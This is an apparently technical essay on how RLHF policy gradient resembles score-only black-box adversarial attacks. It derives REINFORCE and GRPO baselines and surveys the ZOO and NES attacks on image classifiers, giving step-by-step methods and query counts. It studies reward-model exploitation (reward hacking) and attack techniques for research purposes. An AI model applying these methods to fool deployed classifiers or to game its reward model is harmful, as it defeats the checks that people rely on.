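# Policy gradient as a black-box attack: what score-only attacks on image classifiers show about reward models

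## What access an optimizer has to the model that scores it

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list that includes, say, "apple" and "dog". These networks do well on ordinary photographs but are easy to fool. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute how each pixel of an apple photo affects the score for "dog", then change all the pixels slightly to raise that score. The resulting picture still looks like an apple to people, but the network labels it a dog. This method requires the input gradient, which is the derivative of the network's output with respect to each part of its input.

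Developers also train language models against a learned network called a reward model, which stands in for human judgement. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The training procedure tries to raise that number using only the scores, without the reward model's input gradient. Researchers have attacked image classifiers under the same restriction for years, so those attacks may help show whether the procedure can still find responses that the reward model wrongly scores high.

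### Classifiers, reward models and the inputs that fool them

*varieties of doom* (2025), an essay on AI risk, gives the example of noise that makes a classifier label a picture of an apple as a dog. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the same weakness, explains how an attacker finds such noise. To train a network, developers compute how its error changes with each parameter and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. An attacker instead computes how the error changes with each pixel and adjusts the pixels to increase it.

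Changes too small to notice can raise a wrong class's score a lot because their effects add up across the image. Write *s(x)* for that score, where *x* is the list of pixel values, and *g* for the input gradient. After a small change *δ*, the score is roughly *s(x) + g·δ*. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. An attacker who knows *g* can shift each number by a tiny amount *ε* in the direction that raises the score, for a total gain of roughly *ε* times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

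A reward model starts from human choices. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a network that gives the picked response the higher number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this network then does the rating, because asking a person about every response would take too long. The language model under training, which the field calls the policy, writes responses. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The classifier and the reward model play the same part in all this, so one word will do for both: a scorer is a fixed learned model whose output some optimizer tries to raise. (Developers can also update a reward model during training, which complicates the comparison.)

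For an example in text, suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a forum post about a quarrel with a landlord. One response describes the quarrel in two accurate sentences. Another is a run of question marks and half-words begging for help. No rater would pick the second, yet the reward model may score it higher because its training data contained nothing similar to constrain that score. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, notes in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that reward models for language give erroneously high scores to gibberish, even when developers retrain them along the way.

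The doctored apple and the gibberish summary are both adversarial inputs, meaning that they were found by optimization and that the scorer rates them very differently from how the people whose judgement it learned to copy would. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) defines them more narrowly for reward models, as responses that get a high reward, are of low quality, and lie outside the distribution of text that the reward model learned from.

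Neither definition requires the bad response to resemble an original text. Image attacks usually have such a requirement. Adam Gleave, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2020), described the standard set-up as adding a small perturbation to an existing input. But another kind of image attack has long existed. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) contrasts Szegedy and colleagues, who looked for the smallest change that flips the predicted class, with Nguyen and colleagues, who looked for pictures that no person could recognize but that a network classified with 99.99% confidence, such as white noise classified as a lion. The gibberish summary is more like these unrecognizable pictures than like a slightly altered image.

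### Three levels of access

A query is one evaluation of the scorer on one input. The information a query returns determines which attacks the optimizer can use.

| Access | What one query returns | Name of the attack | Who works at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | The score and the input gradient | White-box attack | A researcher who holds the classifier's weights |
| Scores | The scorer's numerical output | Score-based attack | An outsider using a service that reports its confidence; **a policy in training against a reward model** |
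| Labels only | The predicted class, with no number | Label-only attack | An outsider using a service that reports only its answer |

The two lower rows are both black-box attacks. For the picture above, a white-box attacker (top row) gets a gradient with 150,528 components along with every score, while a score-based attacker (middle row) gets only the score. FAR.AI's essay defines these terms differently. There, "black box" means the attacker has only a general idea of how the scorer might work, "gray box" means it can query the scorer, and "white box" means it has the weights and source code. By those definitions, a policy in training would be a gray-box attacker.

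Policy training belongs in the middle row even though the standard method is called "policy gradient". That gradient describes how the policy's output probabilities change with the policy's own weights, and the reward model's score enters the calculation only as a multiplier. Strictly speaking, the training algorithm, not the policy, receives the scores and uses them to change the policy's weights.

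The developer usually has the reward model's weights on the same machines and could compute its input gradient at any time. But a language model writes by picking one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, and the score can't be differentiated through these discrete choices back to the policy. Standard training methods get around this by not using the reward model's gradient at all. The restriction is therefore a by-product of the method and wasn't designed as a safeguard, though one might still hope that it works as one.

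### Would the missing gradient protect a reward model?

The question matters only if reward models have adversarial inputs. FAR.AI's essay says that no known machine-learning system solving a non-trivial problem has ever withstood a well-resourced attack. *varieties of doom* is more optimistic, citing training methods that substantially reduce the problem in image networks, but it grants that they do not fully solve it. It seems safe to assume for now that reward models have adversarial inputs. The disagreement is about whether training a policy against the reward model can reach them.

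The algebra above gives some support to the hope that adversarial inputs are fragile and that a blind search will miss them. Suppose an attacker without the gradient moves every pixel by the same *ε* but picks each direction by coin flip. Their effects on the score then mostly cancel. If the gradient's entries are all of similar size, the typical total effect is smaller than that of the gradient-informed change by a factor of the square root of 150,528, or about 390.

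Sampling looks even worse when successes are very rare. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* imagines a video game in which a player who presses buttons at random has less than a 1 in 10^100 chance of beating the first small boss. A million random playthroughs would almost certainly contain no win, so a system trained on them would learn nothing about winning. The commenter was discussing a different use of sampling, but the same problem applies to a policy gradient, which can only make an output more likely if the policy produces it at least once.

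In Zack M. Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a fictional dialogue about AI risk, the optimist Simplicia makes a related argument that real RLHF is nothing like an unconstrained search for whatever gets the thumbs-up. It reinforces outputs that already earned reward. It often also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of its starting model and becomes enormous for outputs that the starting model would almost never write. If she is right, the search stays among ordinary-looking responses, away from the weird inputs. Little of this argument depends on whether the optimizer has the reward model's gradient. The KL penalty would restrain a white-box optimizer too, and a developer can turn it down.

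The opposing view is that black-box attacks have already shown that attackers don't need gradients. An attacker can query an input, change it slightly, and query it again to see whether the score rose. In the linear approximation, about half of all random changes raise the score a little, so an attacker who keeps those and drops the rest moves toward a high score without seeing a derivative. Nguyen and colleagues found some of their unrecognizable images with evolutionary algorithms, which work in roughly this way.

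*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) says that the policy in RLHF can be viewed as an adversary that exploits the reward model's limited robustness throughout training. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), which is about attacks on agents trained by reinforcement learning, says that training an attacker without access to the target's internals corresponds to a zeroth-order search through a classifier's input space. Such a search uses a function's values but not its derivatives.

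On this view, the video-game argument wrongly assumes that the search must reach the boss in one step. Each update changes the policy, so outputs that were very rare at the start can become common later, as long as the outputs in between also score slightly better than average. The random player learns nothing because the game, as described, gives no credit for getting halfway, whereas a reward model scores every response.

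Whether sampling can find a reward model's errors depends largely on how the score changes around them. Sampling can follow a score that rises steadily between a decent response and a bad one, but it will probably never find an error that raises the score only at one exact string of tokens. Errors are also easier to find when they cover a larger region of possible outputs. An attacker who must keep an image of an apple recognizable has little room to change it, whereas there are a great many gibberish strings, and a search needs to find only one that scores well.

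### FAR.AI's risk grades

FAR.AI's essay is useful here because it separates an optimizer's ability to exploit a scorer from its incentive to do so. It calls the system that people eventually deploy the main system, and any model that helps to train or check it a helper. In RLHF the policy is the main system and the reward model is the helper. The essay then grades five approaches to making AI systems behave as intended:

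| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people to judge work that is hard to judge) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning (the system copies demonstrations) | Medium | Low | Low-Medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification (a system learns to imitate an amplified version of itself) | High | Low | Medium |
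| Auditing tools (used to test a system, not to train it) | Low | Medium | Low-Medium |

Reinforcement learning on a reward model and imitation learning both get "Medium" for ability, but they differ in incentive. In imitation learning, the system only has to match demonstrations, whereas in RLHF, according to the essay, exploiting the helper is part of the main system's training objective.

The paper calls its matrix subjective, and the grades are indeed judgements with no measurement behind them. It says that ability depends on the computing resources available for developing an exploit and on the information the main system has about the helper. It doesn't address the question most relevant here, which is how far, if at all, the "Medium" grade would fall if that information were a single score per response.

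The essay also says that in practice the adversary might be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the routine method for adjusting a network's weights) rather than a cunning opponent. A policy can exploit a reward model without knowing that it exists, because the update rule favours whatever scored well. The essay adds that many algorithms for generating adversarial inputs are much simpler than the networks they defeat, which is a fair reason to doubt that exploitation requires intelligence. But according to a footnote, these simple methods need gradients through the network, so the essay doesn't settle whether simple methods also work with scores alone.

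### Evidence that could decide it

The most plentiful evidence is the record of how many queries score-based attacks on classifiers take, how often they succeed, and how both figures compare with those of a white-box attack on the same network. RLHF makes a great many queries during training. The hopeful view, that a score gives an optimizer too little information to exploit the model, loses its main support if attacks need fewer queries than RLHF makes, but survives if they need vastly more. Label-only attacks work with less information than a policy receives in training, so if they succeed too, it would be hard to argue that a score is too little.

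Most attacks on classifiers, though, use search methods designed for the task, and a policy gradient might be less effective. Attacks that used reinforcement learning are therefore better evidence about reward models than the best results from specialized algorithms.

An even more direct method is to train a policy against a frozen reward model and judge its outputs separately. If the reward model's score keeps rising while people like the outputs less, training has reached inputs that the reward model gets wrong. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes doing this deliberately, using reinforcement learning to train a policy to produce low-quality responses that score high. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) also train an attack policy using only the reward model's numerical output, but they score the policy's tokens directly instead of first converting them to text and back, so it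 can submit sequences that need not be coherent language. This kind of experiment is a good test of whether scores alone are enough to find a reward model's errors, but a weaker test of whether an ordinary policy, held close to fluent text by a KL penalty, would encounter the same errors.

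## How policy gradient estimates a direction from scores alone

For example, a policy might have only three possible responses to a prompt. It gives A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 5. The average score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.1. Training should change the policy's weights to raise this average, so the training algorithm needs to find how the average depends on each weight. It can do this from the scores alone.

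### Deriving the policy gradient

Write *θ* for the policy's weights, *π(y)* for the probability of response *y*, and *s(y)* for its score. The average score *J* is a sum over all possible responses:

*J(θ) = Σ π(y) s(y)*

Changing the weights changes the probabilities. It doesn't change the score of any particular response, because the reward model stays fixed. The gradient of the average with respect to the weights is therefore

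*∇J = Σ s(y) ∇π(y)*

Here *s(y)* is only a multiplier, so the reward model's own gradient never appears.

With three responses, a computer could add up this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, though, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Sampling can't replace the sum as it stands, either. An average over samples weights each response by its probability *π(y)*, and the sum has no such factor. The log-derivative identity supplies one. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the function divided by the function, so *∇π = π ∇log π*, and

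*∇J = Σ π(y) s(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ s(y) ∇log π(y) ]*

where *E* means the average over responses drawn from the policy. Now the algorithm can draw a batch of responses, query the reward model once for each, and average *s(y) ∇log π(y)* over the batch. Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), which goes through the same derivation, also calls it the score-function estimator. That name is confusing here, because the "score function" in it is a statistician's term for *∇log π* and has nothing to do with the reward model's score.

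For a language model, *log π(y)* is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, so its gradient is also a sum over tokens. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives this for any sequence of actions. Each term can be computed by backpropagation, the standard way to find how a network's output depends on its weights. Each sampled response contributes a vector computed from the policy alone, with one entry per weight, and a single number from the reward model. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) therefore describes policy gradient as a zeroth-order method with respect to the reward but a first-order method, one that uses derivatives, with respect to the policy.

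To finish the example, suppose the policy's only weights are three logits, the raw numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. The derivative of *log π(y)* is 1 minus y's probability with respect to y's own logit, and the negative of the corresponding response's probability with respect to each of the other two. Sampling C therefore gives the vector (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8), which the algorithm multiplies by C's score of 5. Averaging these products over all three responses, weighted by their probabilities, gives a gradient of −0.55 for A, −0.03 for B and +0.58 for C. Each entry equals the response's probability times the difference between its score and the average score, 2.1.

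A step of size 1 in this direction changes the probabilities to about 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38 and raises the average score to 2.84. B's logit falls slightly, but its probability rises because A's logit falls much more. The calculation doesn't use the reason for C's score of 5, so the update would be the same whether C were the best answer of the three or the gibberish summary of the landlord quarrel.

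The derivation also requires very little of the scorer. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* lists conditions under which the estimate is right on average, and these concern how smoothly the probabilities depend on the weights. The scores can change abruptly from one response to the next, and they can come from a neural network, a person or a program that prints pass or fail.

### Baselines

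Being right on average doesn't make a single sample useful. If the algorithm happens to draw A, the plain estimator raises A's logit, even though A is the worst response, simply because A's score is positive. The usual remedy is to subtract a number *b*, the baseline, from every score:

*∇J = E[ (s(y) − b) ∇log π(y) ]*

This leaves the average unchanged for any constant *b*. Probabilities sum to 1, so the average of *∇log π* is *Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0*, and the extra term averages to zero. But it changes the individual estimates a lot, as the example shows. Each vector lists the entries for A, B and C.

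| Sampled response | Score | Estimate without a baseline | Estimate with a baseline of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (+0.50, −0.30, −0.20) | (−0.55, +0.33, +0.22) |
| B | 2 | (−1.00, +1.40, −0.40) | (+0.05, −0.07, +0.02) |
| C | 5 | (−2.50, −1.50, +4.00) | (−1.45, −0.87, +2.32) |
| Weighted average | 2.1 | (−0.55, −0.03, +0.58) | (−0.55, −0.03, +0.58) |

Subtracting the average score reduces the variance of a one-sample estimate, summed over the three logits, from 5.39 to 1.24. The best constant to subtract in this example is 2.64, which would reduce the variance to 1.06, so the average score does nearly as well.

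A baseline is especially important with a reward model because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. The raters' choices between pairs of responses constrain only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to all three scores in the example leaves the true gradient unchanged but raises the variance without a baseline to about 6,500. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a more extreme case, in which subtracting a million from rewards between 0 and 1 makes the algorithm take a million times as long.

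### GRPO's choice of baseline and scale

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets its baseline from the samples themselves. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the score. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It calls the result the advantage:

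*advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation*

Suppose a group of ten contains five copies of A, three of B and two of C. The average is 2.1 and the standard deviation is 1.51, so the advantages of A, B and C are −0.73, −0.07 and +1.92. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage as its multiplier. GRPO also clips the objective, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability very far on one batch, and adds a KL penalty. Neither the clipping nor the penalty needs anything from the reward model.

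*DeepSeekMath* makes the same point more generally by writing supervised fine-tuning, PPO, GRPO and several other methods in one form, as a coefficient for each token times the gradient of the policy's log-probability for that token. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1. In PPO and GRPO the reward model influences the update only by helping to set the coefficient. The GRPO run in that paper drew questions from a set of about 144,000 and sampled 64 responses to each, so one pass through the set would take about 9.2 million queries.

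The group average isn't quite a constant, because it includes each response's own score. If we only subtract the average, this multiplies the expected gradient by 63/64 in a group of 64, which hardly matters. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it magnifies small differences as well as making the advantages independent of the reward model's units. In a group of two, responses with scores of 1.00 and 1.01 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as they would with scores of 1 and 5. When all the responses in a group are about equally good, a tiny error in the reward model can determine which way the policy moves.

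If all the scores in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero and there is nothing to learn from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, which keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the three methods as different ways of handling the group's standard deviation, so the scale is a design choice and not part of the policy gradient. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still uses the original formula, with rewards from a rule-based checker. The formula needs no change because a program that checks answers and a neural network that rates them both return one number.

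### Putting a Gaussian around an image

The derivation also applies when the output is an image instead of text. Suppose the scorer is an image classifier, and *s(x)* is the score it gives image *x* for the class the attacker wants. The attacker adds random noise to the current image *x* and submits *x + σu*, where *u* contains one independent standard normal number for each pixel value and *σ* sets the size of the noise. This way of sampling images is a very simple policy whose only weights are the pixel values of *x*.

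The log-density of a submitted image *z = x + σu* is a constant minus *|z − x|² / 2σ²*. Its gradient with respect to the centre is *(z − x)/σ²*, which equals *u/σ*. Substituting this for *∇log π* in the policy gradient gives

*∇E[ s(x + σu) ] = E[ s(x + σu) u ] / σ*

The attacker multiplies each noise pattern by the score it received, averages the results and moves the image in the direction of that average. Modern evolution strategies, which sample variations around a current point and move toward those that score better, use the same estimator. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) used it to train game-playing networks, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used it to attack image classifiers.

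A baseline works here too. Choosing the score of the unperturbed image gives the estimate

*[ s(x + σu) − s(x) ] u / σ*

This estimate is a finite difference. It divides the change in score along a random direction by the step size, and points along that direction if the score rose and against it if the score fell. Salimans et al. and Ilyas et al. instead query mirrored pairs, *x + σu* and *x − σu*, and take the difference, which also cancels any constant offset.

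The estimator follows the slope of *E[s(x + σu)]*, the average score over the cloud, rather than exactly the slope of *s*. Averaging a function over random points near each input is called smoothing. For example, a scorer might take a single number and output 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. At a distance *σ* below the threshold, the input gradient is exactly zero, so a white-box attacker who looks only at that point learns nothing. But about 16% of the noisy samples land above the threshold, so the smoothed score there is about 0.16, with a slope of about 0.24/*σ* toward the threshold. A language-model policy's own randomness has a similar effect, so the average score *J* changes smoothly with the weights even if the score jumps between two texts that differ by one word.

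### What the equivalence theorems establish

Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove this correspondence in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*. They consider a policy that takes one action, *x + σu*, with *u* drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on *x*. A single substitution shows that this policy's expected reward is identical to the smoothed function that zeroth-order methods optimize (Theorem 3.1). If *u* is Gaussian and the baseline is the function's value at the current point, the REINFORCE estimator is identical, term by term, to the finite-difference estimator above (Theorem 3.2). Subtracting *s(x)* to measure a slope is therefore the same as subtracting a baseline in reinforcement learning, and it reduces variance for the same reason.

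The paper overstates its novelty by calling the connection previously unrecognized. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* had already described random search as REINFORCE with a noise distribution centred on the current guess, and Salimans and colleagues derived their estimator from the same identity. Interpreting the finite difference as a baseline is a more useful contribution because it suggests trying other baselines.

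Qiu and colleagues replaced *s(x)* with the average score of the current batch of queries, which is GRPO's group average without the division by the standard deviation. In an attack on a small classifier of handwritten digits, this cut the average number of iterations needed to succeed from about 6,530 to 3,260 with one update rule and from 2,330 to 1,240 with another. Also reusing old queries reduced the counts to about 1,100 and 860. These are averages over five runs, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere. Still, a baseline of the kind used to train language models roughly halved the number of iterations, which is consistent with the two computations being the same.

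Training a language model only partly meets the theorems' conditions. The theorems cover a single step, in which the policy takes one action and receives a score. This restriction matters little, because a reward model usually scores only the finished response, and one can treat the whole response as a single action whose probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities.

A bigger difference is that the image attack moves only the centre of its Gaussian and keeps *σ* fixed, so it goes on trying new images at the same distance from the centre. A language model's weights determine both which responses are common and how much the responses vary. If C's probability in the three-response example climbs to nearly 1, almost every sample is C, the scores in a group are all the same, and learning stops.

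The theorems also assume a continuous input. A pixel can change by a thousandth of its range, but no text lies a thousandth of the way from one sentence to another, and a language model's responses are not one central response plus a little noise. So the model's policy gradient is not literally a set of slopes measured along random directions in the space of texts. The log-derivative identity still holds exactly in both settings, and both methods use only scores.

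Theorem 3.3 extends the result to noise drawn from the surface of a sphere or along one coordinate at a time, by reweighting the samples. This part is less convincing because reweighting is only valid if the samples can land everywhere the Gaussian policy could, and points on a sphere can't. The two formulas agree up to a constant factor, but the samples then estimate the slope of a different smoothed function, as stated in the paper's remarks.

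### Sampling outputs or sampling weights

Policy gradient and evolution strategies get the same information from the scorer but add noise in different places. Policy gradient samples in output space, drawing different responses from the policy while its weights stay fixed. An evolution strategy samples in parameter space. It adds noise to the weights, runs each altered policy, and moves the weights toward the alterations that scored well. This is the Gaussian estimator from the image attack, with the policy's weights in place of the pixels. It doesn't need *∇log π*, so it requires no backpropagation. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes this kind of training as derivative-free optimization with noisy function values.

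When a score changes linearly with the *d* numbers that the optimizer perturbs, the total variance of one finite-difference estimate is *d + 1* times the squared length of the true gradient. In parameter space, *d* is the number of weights. Policy gradient mostly avoids this noise because it computes the effect of the weights exactly. In the three-response example, every estimate is one of three vectors, however many weights the policy has.

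Policy gradient's estimate gets noisier as the output gets longer, because one score multiplies the sum of all the token gradients. Every token adds noise, including those that had nothing to do with the score. Salimans and colleagues calculate that the variance grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the variance of an evolution strategy's estimate doesn't depend on that number.

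Vemula and colleagues prove bounds on how many samples each approach needs to bring the squared length of the gradient below a tolerance *τ*. Sampling in parameter space needs at most on the order of *d²/τ³*. Sampling in output space needs at most on the order of *p²H⁴/τ⁴*, where *p* is the number of dimensions of each action and *H* the number of steps. They checked both dependencies in experiments:

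- A network with 21,840 weights had to name a handwritten digit and received +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. With one decision and many weights, REINFORCE learned faster than a method that perturbs the weights.
- Two simulated robots, a swimmer and a running "cheetah", had very simple linear policies with few weights. Output-space sampling did better over short runs and parameter-space sampling did better as the runs got longer, up to the 200 steps that they tried.

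Both quantities are very large for language models. DeepSeekMath's policy had about 7 billion weights and wrote at most 1,024 tokens per response, so *d²* is about 5 × 10^19 and *H⁴* is about 10^12. The smaller value of *H⁴* favours sampling responses, but the comparison is only a rough guide because the bounds assume continuous actions and leave out constants. They are also upper limits, so the true requirements could be far lower.

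The weight count probably exaggerates the difficulty. Salimans and colleagues point out that duplicating every input and weight of a linear model doubles *d* without making the problem any harder, and they argue that difficulty depends on the number of directions that affect the outcome. Their evolution strategy did slightly better with larger networks. On six simulated robot tasks, it needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as much experience as a strong policy-gradient method to reach the same final performance, a modest difference for a method that ignores the policy's derivatives. Searching the weights of a language model is therefore not necessarily hopeless, and researchers have since tried it.

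*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) goes further and removes the reward model. The method perturbs the policy's weights, shows people pairs of outputs from the original and perturbed policies, and estimates the difference in value from the share who prefer each one. The number of weights appears in every term of the paper's error bound, and the experiments used a small grid world, so it is unclear how well the method would scale to a large model.

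### The alternative: differentiating through the scorer

A white-box optimizer would use the chain rule, which, for a continuous output, splits the effect of the weights on the score into two factors: how the weights change the output, and how the output changes the score. The second factor is the scorer's input gradient. Policy gradient can differentiate only the policy, so it has to estimate how the output affects the score from samples. An evolution strategy on the weights uses neither factor.

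For the Gaussian cloud around an image, the white-box version is

*∇E[ s(x + σu) ] = E[ ∇s(x + σu) ]*

where *∇s* on the right is the input gradient. The left-hand side is the same as in the score-only formula. So a score-based attacker and a white-box attacker who averages gradients over the cloud are estimating the same direction, and the difference lies in how many queries each needs. If *s* is linear, one gradient query gives the answer exactly. For a picture with 150,528 numbers, the score-only attacker would have to average about 150,000 finite differences before the noise was as small as the gradient itself. That would be a severe handicap if an attack needed an accurate gradient, but a rough direction that raises the score may do.

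Even small problems can take many samples to solve without derivatives or a model of the system. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* compares methods for controlling a simple moving object, with only two numbers to tune. Fitting a model of the object's motion to ten observations and calculating the controller from that model worked almost perfectly. Policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples, and the author couldn't get it to converge at all without a baseline and an adaptive step size. This is some of the better evidence for the hope that score-only training is too inefficient to find a reward model's errors, although the model-based method was unusually easy to apply in this problem.

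Using derivatives doesn't always make the estimate less noisy. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* compares the estimators on simple functions of one random number. For *x²*, with *x* drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the score-only estimate of the slope with respect to the mean has a variance of 30 without a baseline, and the white-box estimate has a variance of 4. But when the paper makes an exponential function more sharply peaked, the white-box estimate gets noisier, while the score-only estimate can get less noisy. For a step function, like the threshold in the earlier example, the white-box formula fails because the input gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the score-only formula still works.

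## Attacks that use the classifier's scores

Score-only attacks need far fewer queries now than they did in 2017, when the obvious method took more than half a million to estimate a single gradient of a standard photo classifier. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) measured an attack that fooled a similar network every time, using an average of 74 queries per photo.

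All these attacks start from a photo that the classifier gets right. The attacker submits altered versions and uses the scores to choose the next alteration. In an untargeted attack, the attacker lowers the correct class's score until another class scores higher. In a targeted attack, the attacker raises the score of one chosen wrong class. Training against a reward model is closer to the targeted case, because the policy is also trained to raise one particular score.

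Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train standard networks to distinguish 1,000 classes. The perturbation budget usually limits the change to each pixel value separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.05 lets each value change by up to about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

### One pixel at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO* (short for zeroth-order optimization), estimated the gradient in the most literal way. For each pixel value, the attacker submits two copies of the image, one with that value raised by *h* = 0.0001 and one with it lowered by the same amount. The slope is then roughly

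*ĝᵢ = [ f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x − h eᵢ) ] / 2h*

where *eᵢ* has a 1 at position *i* and zeros elsewhere, and *f* is a loss that the attacker computes from the returned scores. For a targeted attack, the main part of *f* is the log of the highest score among the other classes minus the log of the target's score. The attack succeeds when this gap falls below zero. The logarithm is important because a well-trained classifier often gives almost all its confidence to one class, which would otherwise dominate the loss. A second term penalizes the squared distance from the original image.

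The Inception-v3 network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, which contain 268,203 values. At two queries per value, one full gradient requires 536,406 queries. At ten milliseconds per query, that would take about an hour and a half, and a targeted attack can require hundreds of gradient steps.

In ZOO, the attacker therefore picks some pixel values at random, estimates their slopes, adjusts them and moves on to others, without ever computing a full gradient. Chen, Zhang and colleagues handled 128 values at a time and used Adam, a standard update rule that scales each step according to earlier slopes. One extra query, for the unaltered image, also gives the curvature along every value tested, but an update rule that used the curvature was slower than Adam.

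An attacker can save more queries by restricting the possible changes to the image. The attacker can optimize a noise pattern of only 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values across three color channels, and enlarge it to cover the whole image. If progress stalls, the attacker switches to a 64-by-64 pattern and concentrates on regions that have already changed a lot, usually near the main object. In one targeted attack on a photo of a bagel, the small pattern failed, but the attacker used the places where it had changed most to choose which parts of the larger pattern to work on first.

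The paper reports that, without access to the classifier's gradients, ZOO took longer than the white-box attack it was based on but performed about as well. That attack was one of the strongest at the time. According to the paper, poor gradient estimates can be good enough because some white-box attacks already use only the sign of each entry in the gradient.

An attacker can avoid estimating gradients by attacking a different network whose weights are available and hoping that the same image also fools the classifier. This is less reliable for targeted attacks. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attempt on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, in which only 18% of the targeted images worked on the service.

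### Noise over the whole image

Ilyas and colleagues (2018) changed all the pixels at once, using the Gaussian estimator derived in the previous section. They call it natural evolution strategies (NES). Each step works like this:

1. The attacker submits 50 noisy images in mirrored pairs, with *σ* = 0.001, and computes a rough gradient *ĝ* from the target class's scores.
2. Every pixel value moves by 0.01 in the direction given by the sign of its entry in *ĝ*.
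3. Any value now more than 0.05 from the original goes back to that limit. This is the projection onto the perturbation budget.

As a formula, with *x₀* the original image:

*x ← clip( x + 0.01 · sign(ĝ), x₀ − 0.05, x₀ + 0.05 )*

Using only the signs suits a budget that limits each value separately. If the score were linear, the best picture within the budget would have every value at its limit, no matter how little that value affected the score. Five steps in the same direction are enough to reach the limit.

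The main experiment attacked an Inception-v3 network whose accuracy was 78%. Ilyas and colleagues chose 1,000 ImageNet test images and a random target class for each, and stopped an attack if it reached a million queries. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps. That is about 2% of the queries needed to estimate one full gradient pixel by pixel.

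*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives the same success rate for this kind of attack and a mean of 24,780 queries. The mean is more than twice the median in the later version, which suggests that a minority of difficult images took a large share of the queries. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time with a mean of 4,910 queries.

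Both versions report that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation methods such as ZOO. The comparison is rough because ZOO penalizes the overall size of the change, whereas NES limits the change to each pixel value. The 2018 version gives this difference as its reason for not comparing the two directly.

The number of queries also depends on what the attacker wants. The 2017 version includes an attack on ten images that had to keep fooling the classifier when rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. At each step, the attacker had to raise the target's average score over many rotations. The finished images fooled the network in 95.7% of random rotations, but they took an average of 3.78 million queries each, about 150 times as many as the ordinary attack, even though the pixel budget was twice as large. Errors that survive many variations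 of an input may therefore take far more queries to find than errors on one exact image.

### When a service shows only its top answer

Many commercial services don't return a score for every class. If a service returns only the winning class and its score, an attacker who starts with a photo of skiers and wants it classified as "dog" sees no score for "dog", and so can't tell which changes to the photo would raise it.

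Ilyas and colleagues got around this by starting from a photo of the target class. The service already labels this picture "dog", so the attacker can see the score. The attacker then moves the picture as close to the skier photo as possible while the service still returns "dog", uses NES to raise the score for "dog" so the picture can move closer again, and repeats the two steps. The allowed difference from the skier photo starts at 0.5 per pixel value and shrinks until it reaches the budget.

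Given only the top class and its score, this attack on Inception-v3 succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 images, with a median of 49,624 queries. Hiding the other 999 scores raised the median number of queries to a little over four times what it was with all the scores visible, and lowered the success rate by less than six percentage points. A policy in training doesn't face this restriction, because a reward model returns a score for every response.

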